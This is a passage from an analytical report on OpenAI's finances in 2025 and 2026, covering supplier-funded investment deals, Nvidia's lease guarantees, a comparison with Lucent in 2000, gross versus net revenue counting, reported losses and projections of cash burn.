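Critics argue that OpenAI's orders make demand for computing look larger than it is, because its suppliers provided some of the money for them. If so, other companies might build chip factories and power plants to meet demand that will disappear when the investments stop.

Huang answered that Nvidia invests in companies such as OpenAI to deepen technical cooperation, spread the use of its software and own part of "once-in-a-generation" companies, according to a summary by the brokerage Longport. On its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia cited OpenAI's users, business customers and margins as signs that the demand was real. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also gave commercial reasons for its deal, saying that many developers and companies were eager to run services based on OpenAI's models on AWS. Altman said that Amazon's infrastructure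 and global reach would help OpenAI get its AI to businesses and users.

The companies making these statements have an obvious interest, but Nvidia's sales figures give the statements some support. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and $293.6 billion for the nine months to that date. If OpenAI had received the whole $30 billion in those nine months and spent all of it on Nvidia chips, its purchases would have made up about 10% of Nvidia's revenue. The true share is probably smaller, since OpenAI also pays for salaries, electricity and other suppliers.

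OpenAI evidently wanted a great deal of computing capacity even when the seller was not offering to buy its shares. It signed its $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025, before Amazon had any disclosed stake, and it agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft without getting a new investment in return. The two deals make up about three-quarters of the $388 billion of cloud services it has committed to buy from the two companies.

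But OpenAI could commit to buying so much capacity partly because it expected investors to keep funding it, and the largest of those investors turned out to be suppliers. A more defensible criticism is therefore that supplier money lets OpenAI buy capacity sooner, and in larger amounts, than its customers' payments would allow. Whether that is a distortion or a sensible investment depends on whether those payments eventually catch up with the spending.

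Another type of Nvidia deal is easier to criticize. Nvidia sells equipment to smaller cloud companies and promises to rent the capacity itself if they can't find other customers. These promises usually last six years and totaled $36 billion in July 2026. Nvidia records the sale at the start, but if the cloud companies don't find other customers, it will have paid for part of its own revenue and might become the main user of its own chips. Nvidia argues that these companies have strong demand and lack only the means to build. Its obligation falls as they sign up other customers.

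### Does it inflate the valuation?

The second claim is that suppliers will pay too much for OpenAI's shares because they can make up the difference on sales to OpenAI. The 65-cent example shows the incentive exists, and it could be large for Amazon. If Amazon earned 35 cents on each dollar of the additional $100 billion, it would make $35 billion over eight years. It could lose 70% of its $50 billion investment and still roughly break even, provided OpenAI would not have bought the services otherwise.

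Amazon and Nvidia had an incentive to overpay, but that doesn't prove they did. SoftBank, T. Rowe Price, Fidelity and other investors bought into the same round, and most of them don't sell chips or cloud services to OpenAI. A fund manager gains nothing from AWS's profits, so it has no reason to pay more than it thinks the shares are worth.

This defense has two weaknesses. SoftBank also backs the company that will be OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, and the funds and other smaller investors supplied less than a tenth of the round. The funds' purchases show that some independent buyers would pay the round's price for a modest number of shares. It is much less certain that OpenAI could have raised $122 billion from such buyers at the same pre-money valuation of $730 billion, especially since bids for existing shares were about 10% below the round's valuation within days.

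The suppliers were also negotiating with OpenAI over the price of computing. A high share price lets OpenAI raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares, but high prices for cloud services can offset that gain. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether this happened, because the companies have kept the prices in their cloud contracts secret.

### Who would lose if OpenAI faltered?

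The third claim is the hardest to answer. A company that both invests in OpenAI and supplies it can lose its investment and a customer at the same time, and Nvidia could also have to pay under its guarantees.

If OpenAI failed when Nvidia's guarantees were at their limit, Nvidia would lose its $30 billion investment and owe up to $105 billion, for a total of up to $135 billion. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October, so that total would be about two quarters' profit at that rate. Nvidia could survive that, and it would have some time to pay, since the guarantees cover rent and power over 20 years, and SB Energy might find another tenant.

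Nvidia's guarantees of OpenAI's rent would probably come due in a bad year for Nvidia. OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints, when Nvidia's other customers would also be cutting their orders. Nvidia would then have to pay OpenAI's rent after its own profits had already fallen. An insurer avoids this problem by insuring houses in many cities, but Nvidia has guaranteed the rent of a large customer in its own industry.

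Nvidia's main reply to critics is that it depends less on OpenAI than it used to. In August, Nvidia (2026) said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, but that several leading developers were now expanding in parallel. Nvidia thereby concedes that the critics were right about 2025. But OpenAI's failure alone would do less damage now, because a rival such as Anthropic might take over some of its customers and even its data centers.

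The suppliers have spread their investments as well. Amazon and Microsoft both own stakes in Anthropic, and Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies, including OpenAI, in July 2026. That protects them if one AI developer loses to another, but not if businesses and consumers want less AI than the developers expect, which is the outcome critics fear most.

### The telecoms boom around 2000

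Critics often compare these deals with loans that equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel made to new telecoms companies during the boom in telephone and internet networks around 2000. The new companies used the loans to buy the lenders' equipment. The lenders' sales grew quickly until the new companies ran out of cash and defaulted.

Lucent's dealings with Winstar, which provided wireless broadband to businesses, show how a supplier's financing of a customer could go wrong. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and its bankruptcy trustee later sued Lucent. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its revenue targets. In 2009, an appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million. No court or regulator has made a similar finding about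 OpenAI's suppliers.

Relative to annual sales, Nvidia is about as exposed as Lucent was. Lucent's promises to finance customers reached about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is also about a quarter of its annual sales, estimated by multiplying its sales for the three months to October by four. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's exposure because most of its guarantees have not yet taken effect, but it also leaves out Nvidia's share purchases, which add to that exposure.

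The companies differ much more in how easily they could absorb a loss. Lucent's profit was about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2000, so its commitments equaled more than six years of profit at that rate. Nvidia could cover its guarantees with less than two quarters of profit at its recent rate.

Amazon and Nvidia also bought shares, whereas Lucent mostly made loans. A shareholder cannot push a struggling customer into bankruptcy by demanding its money back. But Nvidia's guarantees make the situation more like 2000, because they support leases with fixed payments, and a landlord or lender can act when a tenant misses a payment.

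Supporters also point out that telecoms companies laid far more cable than anyone used, while AI companies are short of chips. Huang said in November 2025 that the chips in cloud data centers were "sold out", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The shortage is a real difference, but it shows only that customers use all the capacity at current prices. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and some of the companies renting the chips need investors' money to pay the rent.

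### Warnings from the Bank of England and the IMF

Public institutions have mostly worried about the AI boom as a whole rather than about OpenAI's suppliers. The Bank of England came closest to the criticism of circular deals in its Financial Stability Report of December 2025. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of it coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. It warned that closer links between AI companies and lenders, and among AI companies themselves, could increase losses on loans if share prices fell.

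The International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was less worried in October 2025. He said AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of US economic output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the internet boom between 1995 and 2000. He also thought a crash would do less harm to the financial system because companies had not relied on debt to pay for the boom, so shareholders would bear most of the losses. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices could reduce global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points.

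Gourinchas's point about debt was reasonable when he made it, but it applies less well to OpenAI's 2026 financing. SoftBank borrowed the full $30 billion it invested, and Nvidia's guarantees are meant to help a developer borrow. If OpenAI failed now, banks and bondholders could lose money as well as its shareholders.

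## What OpenAI's revenue figures count

When the round closed, OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month. OpenAI has to pay for its contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers largely out of revenue, so investors cared about this figure almost as much as the valuation. Because OpenAI was a private company, it did not have to publish accounts that would let outsiders check the figure. Six months later, two widely reported figures for OpenAI's revenue at the same point in time differed by about $20 billion.

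### Recognized and annualized revenue

Recognized revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts as it delivers what customers have bought. If someone pays $240 on December 1 for a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the cash immediately, but it recognizes $20 of revenue in December and the other $220 over the next 11 months. Listed companies must report recognized revenue every quarter.

Annualized revenue, or run rate, scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, define it as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Accounting rules do not define it, so some companies multiply a quarter's revenue by four instead, or add up the contracts they expect to bill over the next 12 months. OpenAI combines subscription sales with a "yearly projection of recent product usage",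 according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*. Usage revenue is less secure, because a developer who pays for each request can stop at any time.

At $2 billion a month, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $24 billion. OpenAI would earn that amount in a year if its monthly revenue stayed the same. Because its revenue was growing, it had earned much less over the previous 12 months and could expect to earn more over the next 12.

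OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was much higher than its revenue for the year. News reports put its 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, a figure that OpenAI left out of its March announcement. Its annualized revenue had reached $21.4 billion by the end of the year, according to a report by The Information relayed in RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. The two figures are roughly consistent. OpenAI said it was making $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024, or $4 billion a year. If its run rate rose steadily from $4 billion to $21.4 billion during 2025, it averaged $12.7 billion, close to the reported $13.1 billion.

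### Businesses, subscribers and advertising

Businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March 2026, or at least $800 million a month. Consumers therefore provided at most $1.2 billion a month, or about $24 for each of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers. That is plausible, since the standard plan cost $20 a month and the most expensive plan cost far more.

ChatGPT's audience had grown more slowly than its revenue. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and more than 900 million a year later, an increase of about 80%. Only about one weekly user in 18 was a subscriber. OpenAI hoped to earn advertising revenue from people on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion*.

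OpenAI said this advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. That is about $8.3 million a month, so even if the pilot had sold ads at that rate from its first day, it would have earned less than $12 million in six weeks. The figure was good evidence that advertisers were interested, but it was only about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

Advertising grew quickly afterwards. According to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, its run rate was $3 billion by early December, or about 6% of the company's total.

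### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI sells some of its services through partners, mainly Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. The partner collects the customer's money and keeps part of it. Under the gross method, the AI company records the customer's full payment as revenue and the partner's cut as a cost. Under the net method, it records only the part it receives.

Suppose a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $40:

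| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $60 |
| Partner's cut, recorded as a cost | $40 | None |
| Left for the AI company | $60 | $60 |

The AI company keeps $60 either way, but the gross method makes its revenue look two-thirds larger and its profit per dollar of sales look smaller.

Companies can't simply pick the method they prefer. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic treats cloud companies such as Amazon as a sales channel and counts the full payment, while OpenAI counts only its share of certain partner sales. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules because the companies judge their roles in the sale differently.

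### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion.

The $20 billion difference came from how revenue was counted, not from lost sales. The $70 billion figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, while the lower figure was net, Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, citing a source. According to Mills's sources, investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

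OpenAI also stood to benefit from the larger figure, since it was then in early talks to raise at least $30 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI seeks $30bn at a $1.4tn valuation as revenue nears $70bn*. But the sources say investors asked for the figure, and nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to mislead them. The problem began when news organizations published it without explaining how it differed from OpenAI's usual one.

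The $20 billion difference is therefore the part of partner sales that partners kept. It is separate from the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft under another agreement. Neither Mills nor Wheatley mentions that payment as part of the difference, and a company would normally record it as a cost.

OpenAI has not published how it splits sales with its partners, but the two totals set a minimum for the partners' average share. If all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have kept 29%. OpenAI sells many subscriptions directly, so the partners' actual share was probably much larger. If they kept half, customers were spending $40 billion a year through partners; if they kept 80%, the figure was $25 billion. Shares this large would be very high for a company that only resells a product, but they make more sense for a cloud company that also runs the models on its own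 chips.

These estimates depend on the $70 billion figure, which is doubtful. 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, cites a Bloomberg report that investors tried to put the two companies' figures on the same basis but decided they lacked the information to do so accurately. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI expected to reach about $70 billion by the end of the year under its own net method. So the same number circulated that autumn as both a gross estimate for September and a net forecast for December.

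Reports also disagreed about the period that OpenAI's growth rate covered. According to Wheatley, OpenAI told investors that its run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, but *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) called this a year-over-year increase. That cannot be right, because if $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier, OpenAI's run rate in September 2025 would have been about $28 billion, well above the $21.4 billion it reached that December.

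### Why AI shares fell

The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on October 8, its worst day since mid-August. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI, fell 5.5%, the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8%, and Nvidia fell 2.9%. Futures on US technology shares rebounded the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

Shares fell even though customers were paying as much as before, because Oracle and CoreWeave depend on the money that reaches OpenAI, which the net figure measures better. Investors who had taken the $70 billion figure at face value had reason to reconsider whether OpenAI could pay for all the capacity it had ordered.

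Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought either method was acceptable if a company used it consistently. He objected more to the attention paid to annualized revenue, which he compared to studying a kindergartner's report card, according to 董. He wanted investors to ask how much the companies would have to sell to cover their spending and justify their valuations.

### A slow spring and a fast summer

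OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on November 4 that the first half of 2026 had been very hard for the company, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026). He said growth had picked up after OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June. He also credited its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an application for office tasks. The reported run rates fit his account:

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
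|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | $21.4 billion | RTÉ |
| End of February 2026 | More than $25 billion | RTÉ |
| End of June 2026 | About $28 billion | Calculated from Wheatley |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Wheatley |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Deutscher |

The June figure rests on the assumption that OpenAI measured its 77% growth on the net basis. If so, its run rate rose by only about 13% in the four months after February, then by 77% in the next three. OpenAI announced the $122 billion round early in those four months and described its growth confidently in the announcement.

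GPT-5.6 could not have added much revenue before July. OpenAI staggered its release while the US government vetted it (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*), so most of any effect would have come in the third quarter. That timing supports Brockman, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the model and how much from the products built on it. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, already had more than 2 million weekly users in March, five times as many as three months earlier. Total revenue still grew slowly that spring, so the surge in users evidently did not bring in much money right away.

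Business customers contributed most of the summer's growth. OpenAI's run rate from business customers rose 107% in the third quarter, and Brockman said in November that they accounted for more than half of revenue. OpenAI had expected business revenue only to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026.

If businesses accounted for half of the $50 billion run rate at the end of September, their part of it had risen from about $12 billion to $25 billion in three months, while consumer revenue had risen about 55%, from about $16 billion to $25 billion. Coding and office tools were therefore probably the largest cause of the recovery, but ordinary ChatGPT users also contributed substantially.

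### No growth in October and November

The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that OpenAI's run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November. The newspaper's sources blamed a disappointing launch of the GPT-6.2 model, and said that neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected. Deutscher writes that the company had expected nearly 20% more, which would be just under $60 billion. But 박 writes that the run rate was about 20% below an internal forecast, which would put the forecast at about $62 billion.

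OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also reported that the company pointed to these two businesses. The reply does not contradict the report. If advertising was growing while total revenue stayed flat, other revenue must have been shrinking slightly.

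AI shares fell again on December 4. CoreWeave lost 12%, and its competitors Nebius and Iren each lost 11%, although news that Nvidia would probably miss a deadline for its quarterly filing also hurt technology shares that day. The October report had changed how people counted OpenAI's sales. The December report was worse news because it meant that customers were spending less than OpenAI had planned for. However, two months is a short period, and OpenAI had recovered from a longer slow spell earlier in the year.

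The stall need not have prevented OpenAI from meeting its forecast for the full year. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of actual revenue in 2026. The run rates allow a rough check, if revenue moved steadily between the reported dates and stayed flat in December:

| Period in 2026 | Average run rate | Revenue earned |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $24.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
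| July to September | $39.1 billion | $9.8 billion |
| October to December | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Full year | | $34.7 billion |

OpenAI could therefore bring in about $35 billion of revenue in 2026 even without any growth in the last quarter. That is nearly 50% more than its annualized March revenue of $24 billion, but well below its annualized November revenue of $50 billion. The stall would do more harm in 2027, because OpenAI would start the year with lower monthly revenue than it had planned.

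### Growing "four times faster" than Alphabet and Meta

In March, OpenAI said it was growing revenue four times faster than the companies that defined the internet and mobile eras, "including Alphabet and Meta". It did not explain what it measured or which years it compared, and the result depends heavily on both.

OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, three years after it launched ChatGPT. Google, now part of Alphabet, had $10.6 billion in 2006, eight years after it was founded, according to SaaStr. Facebook, now Meta, passed $12 billion in 2014, its tenth year. By this count, OpenAI reached a similar size about 2.7 times as fast as Google and 3.3 times as fast as Facebook.

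But this comparison counts from founding for the older companies and from the launch of ChatGPT, its most successful product, for OpenAI. Counted from its founding in 2015, OpenAI took ten years, about as long as Facebook and longer than Google. Counting from ChatGPT is defensible, since OpenAI spent its early years as a research laboratory with little to sell, but it makes the company's growth look faster.

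Comparing growth from a similar annual revenue avoids having to choose a starting date. Google reported revenue growth of 56% in 2007, and Facebook reported 44% in 2015. If OpenAI earns $35 billion in 2026, its revenue will have grown about 167%, three times Google's rate and nearly four times Facebook's. That would be an increase of about $22 billion in a year, compared with $6 billion for Google and $5.5 billion for Facebook. Adjusting for inflation would narrow those gaps somewhat.

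"Four times" is therefore at the upper end of what the figures support, but OpenAI's growth was exceptional by any measure that starts with ChatGPT. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) concluded in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as, or faster than, any previous company of their size. It noted that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year.

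OpenAI's claim about how its growth compared with Google's and Facebook's was weakest in the months when the company made it. OpenAI's revenue run rate grew by about 32% in the first half of 2026, equivalent to 74% over a full year. That annual rate was only about 1.3 times Google's growth in 2007 and 1.7 times Facebook's in 2015.

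## Losses, cash burn and the pressure to turn a profit

Reports based on the same accounts put OpenAI's loss for 2025 at about $8 billion, $21 billion or $38.5 billion. The figures differ because each includes different costs.

### Four ways to measure a loss

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after a company pays the direct costs of serving its customers. OpenAI's main direct cost is running finished models. An operating loss is the amount by which all operating costs, including research, marketing and administration, exceed revenue. A net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in from the business, not counting money from investors.

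A company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money, as in this invented example:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 |
| Cost of serving customers | −$40 |
| Gross profit | $60 |
| Research | −$130 |
| Marketing and administration | −$30 |
| Operating loss | −$100 |
| Rise in the value of investors' rights | −$50 |
| Net loss | −$150 |
| Costs that used no cash: investors' rights ($50) and share-based pay ($20) | +$70 |
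| Cash burn | −$80 |

The company's gross margin is 60%, but it spends so much on research that it loses a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Adding customers would reduce the loss only if gross profit grew faster than the other costs.

The operating loss includes $20 of pay that employees received in shares instead of cash. Existing owners bear this cost through dilution.

The $50 charge is stranger because it grows as the company becomes more valuable. Suppose a company has given an investor the right to buy a share for $10. If the share price rises from $15 to $25, that right becomes worth about $10 more. Accounting rules can require the company to treat the right as a debt, so it records a $10 loss even though it has paid nobody.

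Cash burn can also be larger than the operating loss. If the company in the example had bought $60 of servers, it would have paid for them at once but spread the cost over several years in its accounts.

### The leaked accounts for 2025

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which were leaked from OpenAI's audited accounts and independently verified by the Financial Times.

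| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Gross margin (calculated) | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
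| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | $5.09 billion | $38.53 billion |

OpenAI's research alone cost more than its revenue in both years. About half of the $34 billion it spent in 2025, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, mostly for developing and running models.

The net loss was much larger than the operating loss because of a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible rights and warrants. Interest and other items reduced the total loss slightly, to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of that loss to minority owners within the group, which left $38.53 billion.

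Before the October 2025 reorganization, OpenAI's investors held rights that could convert into shares, and accounting rules treated those rights as debts. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that these debts grew on paper because OpenAI's valuation rose. Excluding the resulting charge and other non-cash items, the loss was about $8 billion.

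That figure is a reasonable guide to how much cash OpenAI used, but it understates what the business cost to run because it leaves out share-based pay and computing obtained with credits from Microsoft. Once the credits ran out, OpenAI would have to pay for such computing in cash.

Earlier reports made OpenAI's spending look smaller because they left out these items. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company expected to spend $22 billion that year and lose $9 billion. The accounts show $12 billion more in spending, most of it probably non-cash costs.

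### Larger losses in 2026

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). The Information took the figures from documents OpenAI had shared with shareholders. 龙 (2026) also reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion and a net loss of more than $21.3 billion for the quarter in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

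About $12.4 billion of that net loss came from another rise in the value of convertible rights and warrants. A person familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times that the 2025 charge should not recur after the reorganization, but a similar charge followed in the next quarter. 龙 links the new charge partly to the creation of the OpenAI Foundation, whose warrant becomes more valuable as OpenAI's share price rises.

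In the second quarter, revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion and the operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Other reports gave an "adjusted" loss of $10.1 billion, which leaves out share-based pay.

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the adjusted loss rose again in the third quarter, to $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Share-based pay added $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Together, these equal the $13.5 billion operating loss that the Financial Times reported.

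| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Cash burn | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | about $9 billion (forecast) | Leaked audited accounts; burn from internal forecasts |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $3.7 billion | Documents for shareholders, reported by The Information |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | Not available | Figures given to investors, reported by The Wall Street Journal |
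| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | Not available | Documents for investors, seen by The Wall Street Journal; Financial Times |

None of these figures comes from a public statement by OpenAI or from an investor's regulatory filing. The 2026 figures are also unaudited, as far as is known, so they are somewhat less reliable than the 2025 accounts.

The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than an earlier forecast. After burning $3.7 billion in the first quarter, OpenAI would have to burn $41.3 billion in the remaining nine months to reach that total, or almost $14 billion a quarter.

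Operating losses alone probably don't explain all of the cash burn. If OpenAI's second-quarter burn equaled its adjusted loss of $10.1 billion, the company would burn about $15.6 billion a quarter in the second half, well above the third quarter's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. Unless losses jump at the end of the year, the extra cash presumably pays for things like equipment, deposits and older bills.

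### Projections and the break-even date

OpenAI's forecasts have generally worsened. In early internal documents, the company expected to lose a total of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028 and make a $14 billion profit in 2029, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. By November 2025, it expected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 alone and a profit by 2030, according to Fortune.

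In early 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $25 billion in cash that year and $57 billion in 2027, about $30 billion more over the two years than it had previously expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company then expected positive cash flow in 2030, when it would take in $39 billion more than it spent. The expected turning point was about a year later than in the first forecast, although profit and positive cash flow aren't quite the same thing.

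OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion in 2028 even if its sales doubled from 2027, and to spend roughly $122 billion that year on computing for research alone, according to The Paypers. The entire funding round would cover about one year of that computing. *OpenAI, Anthropic Forecast $121B Compute Burn, Revealing AI's True Cost* (Smith), an AI-generated article, traces a nearly identical figure for computing to a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents.

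In a July 2026 presentation to investors, OpenAI projected that it would burn a total of $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, called this an improvement, even though OpenAI had raised its computing budget. The company must therefore have expected considerably more revenue, or savings elsewhere. BriefTea's *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030* reports that OpenAI forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030.

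The July total is hard to reconcile with positive cash flow in 2030. The earlier forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2028 add up to $167 billion, which leaves a net burn of $111 billion for 2029 and 2030. If OpenAI still had positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030, it would have to burn $150 billion the year before. The July forecast was more likely based on a later break-even date or a much higher burn in 2028.

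In its December 2026 outlook, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The outlook was less alarming than the 2026 figure alone, because the two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. If the 2027 forecast holds, OpenAI had mostly moved spending from 2027 into 2026.

### How long $122 billion would last

If OpenAI kept burning cash at its rate from the first quarter of 2026, $122 billion would last about eight years, but at the projected rates it would last just over two. Under the December outlook, OpenAI would burn $41.3 billion from April to December 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, leaving $40.7 billion. At the projected 2028 rate of $85 billion a year, the remainder would run out in June 2028.

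OpenAI also had about $40 billion in cash and securities before the round, according to 龙, which would buy it several more months:

| Projected burn | $122 billion alone, from April 2026 | With the earlier $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 forecast, with $85 billion in 2028 | July 2028 | December 2028 |
| December 2026 outlook, with $85 billion in 2028 | June 2028 | November 2028 |

These dates assume that every investor pays in full and that OpenAI can spend down to its last dollar. A company with large bills has to raise more money well before its cash runs out. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the $122 billion gave OpenAI flexibility over when to list its shares, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). That was fair, but the projected burn gave it perhaps two years of flexibility, compared with the eight suggested by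 its first-quarter figures.

The estimate for 2027 also depends on fast growth. OpenAI projected revenue of $105 billion for that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), three times its projection for 2026. If revenue fell short by a fifth and costs stayed the same, cash burn would be $61 billion instead of $40 billion, and the round's money would run out in March 2028. A shortfall is quite possible, since OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October or November.

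### Who wanted a smaller loss

Some existing shareholders were disappointed by the second-quarter results because they had expected OpenAI to close the gap with Anthropic faster, according to CBINEWS. Dina, citing CNBC, reports that investors wanted a clearer view of the company's finances before it went public. This pressure was mild compared with 2025, when investors could withhold money unless OpenAI removed its profit caps.

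Prospective public shareholders could apply more pressure, because they would see audited accounts and could easily buy shares in a competitor instead. The Paypers cites a PitchBook analysis that Anthropic's disclosures would set a benchmark for OpenAI's price. Anthropic published its accounts in its listing documents on November 2, and the comparison was unflattering for OpenAI:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
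|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 135% | 3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI and Anthropic count partner sales differently, but this explains little of the gap. Even if OpenAI's revenue were 40% higher under Anthropic's method, its operating loss would still equal about 96% of revenue.

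Anthropic's results also suggested that an AI company can grow without heavy losses. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, almost as fast as OpenAI's. In 2025 it expected to break even in 2028, but it reported a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI, however, has the extra expense of serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

Lenders showed their doubts mostly through the terms they demanded, such as the guarantees from SoftBank and Nvidia. OpenAI would have needed less of this backing if it had been profitable.

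There was reportedly concern inside OpenAI too: The Paypers writes that the finance chief had questioned whether its data center spending was sustainable.

### The case for spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI presents its spending as an investment. When the round closed, it said the money was "helping build the infrastructure layer for intelligence itself", according to AFP. The argument is that data centers take years to build, so a company that waits for revenue before ordering them will have too little capacity when customers arrive. The argument is also that answers become cheaper to produce and each addition to capacity brings in more revenue. On this view, cutting back to show an early profit would lose customers to rivals and give up larger profits later.

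This reasoning is sound if customers would pay for more than OpenAI can supply. Altman said in 2025 that a capacity shortage forced the company to limit use. But in the summer of 2026, according to CBINEWS, OpenAI cut the prices of its two newest models as businesses watched their AI spending and moved work to cheaper Chinese systems. A company that can't meet demand at its current prices has little reason to lower them. Revenue then rose by almost half in one quarter, so OpenAI evidently had the capacity to serve many more paying customers. It may still have been short of computing power for research, but research doesn't bring in money immediately.

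The premise about falling costs is harder to check. Developers pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, but there is no reliable public figure for what a token costs OpenAI to produce. Gross margin is the nearest substitute. Audited figures show that it rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. OpenAI therefore kept more of each dollar of sales, which is consistent with tokens costing less to produce.

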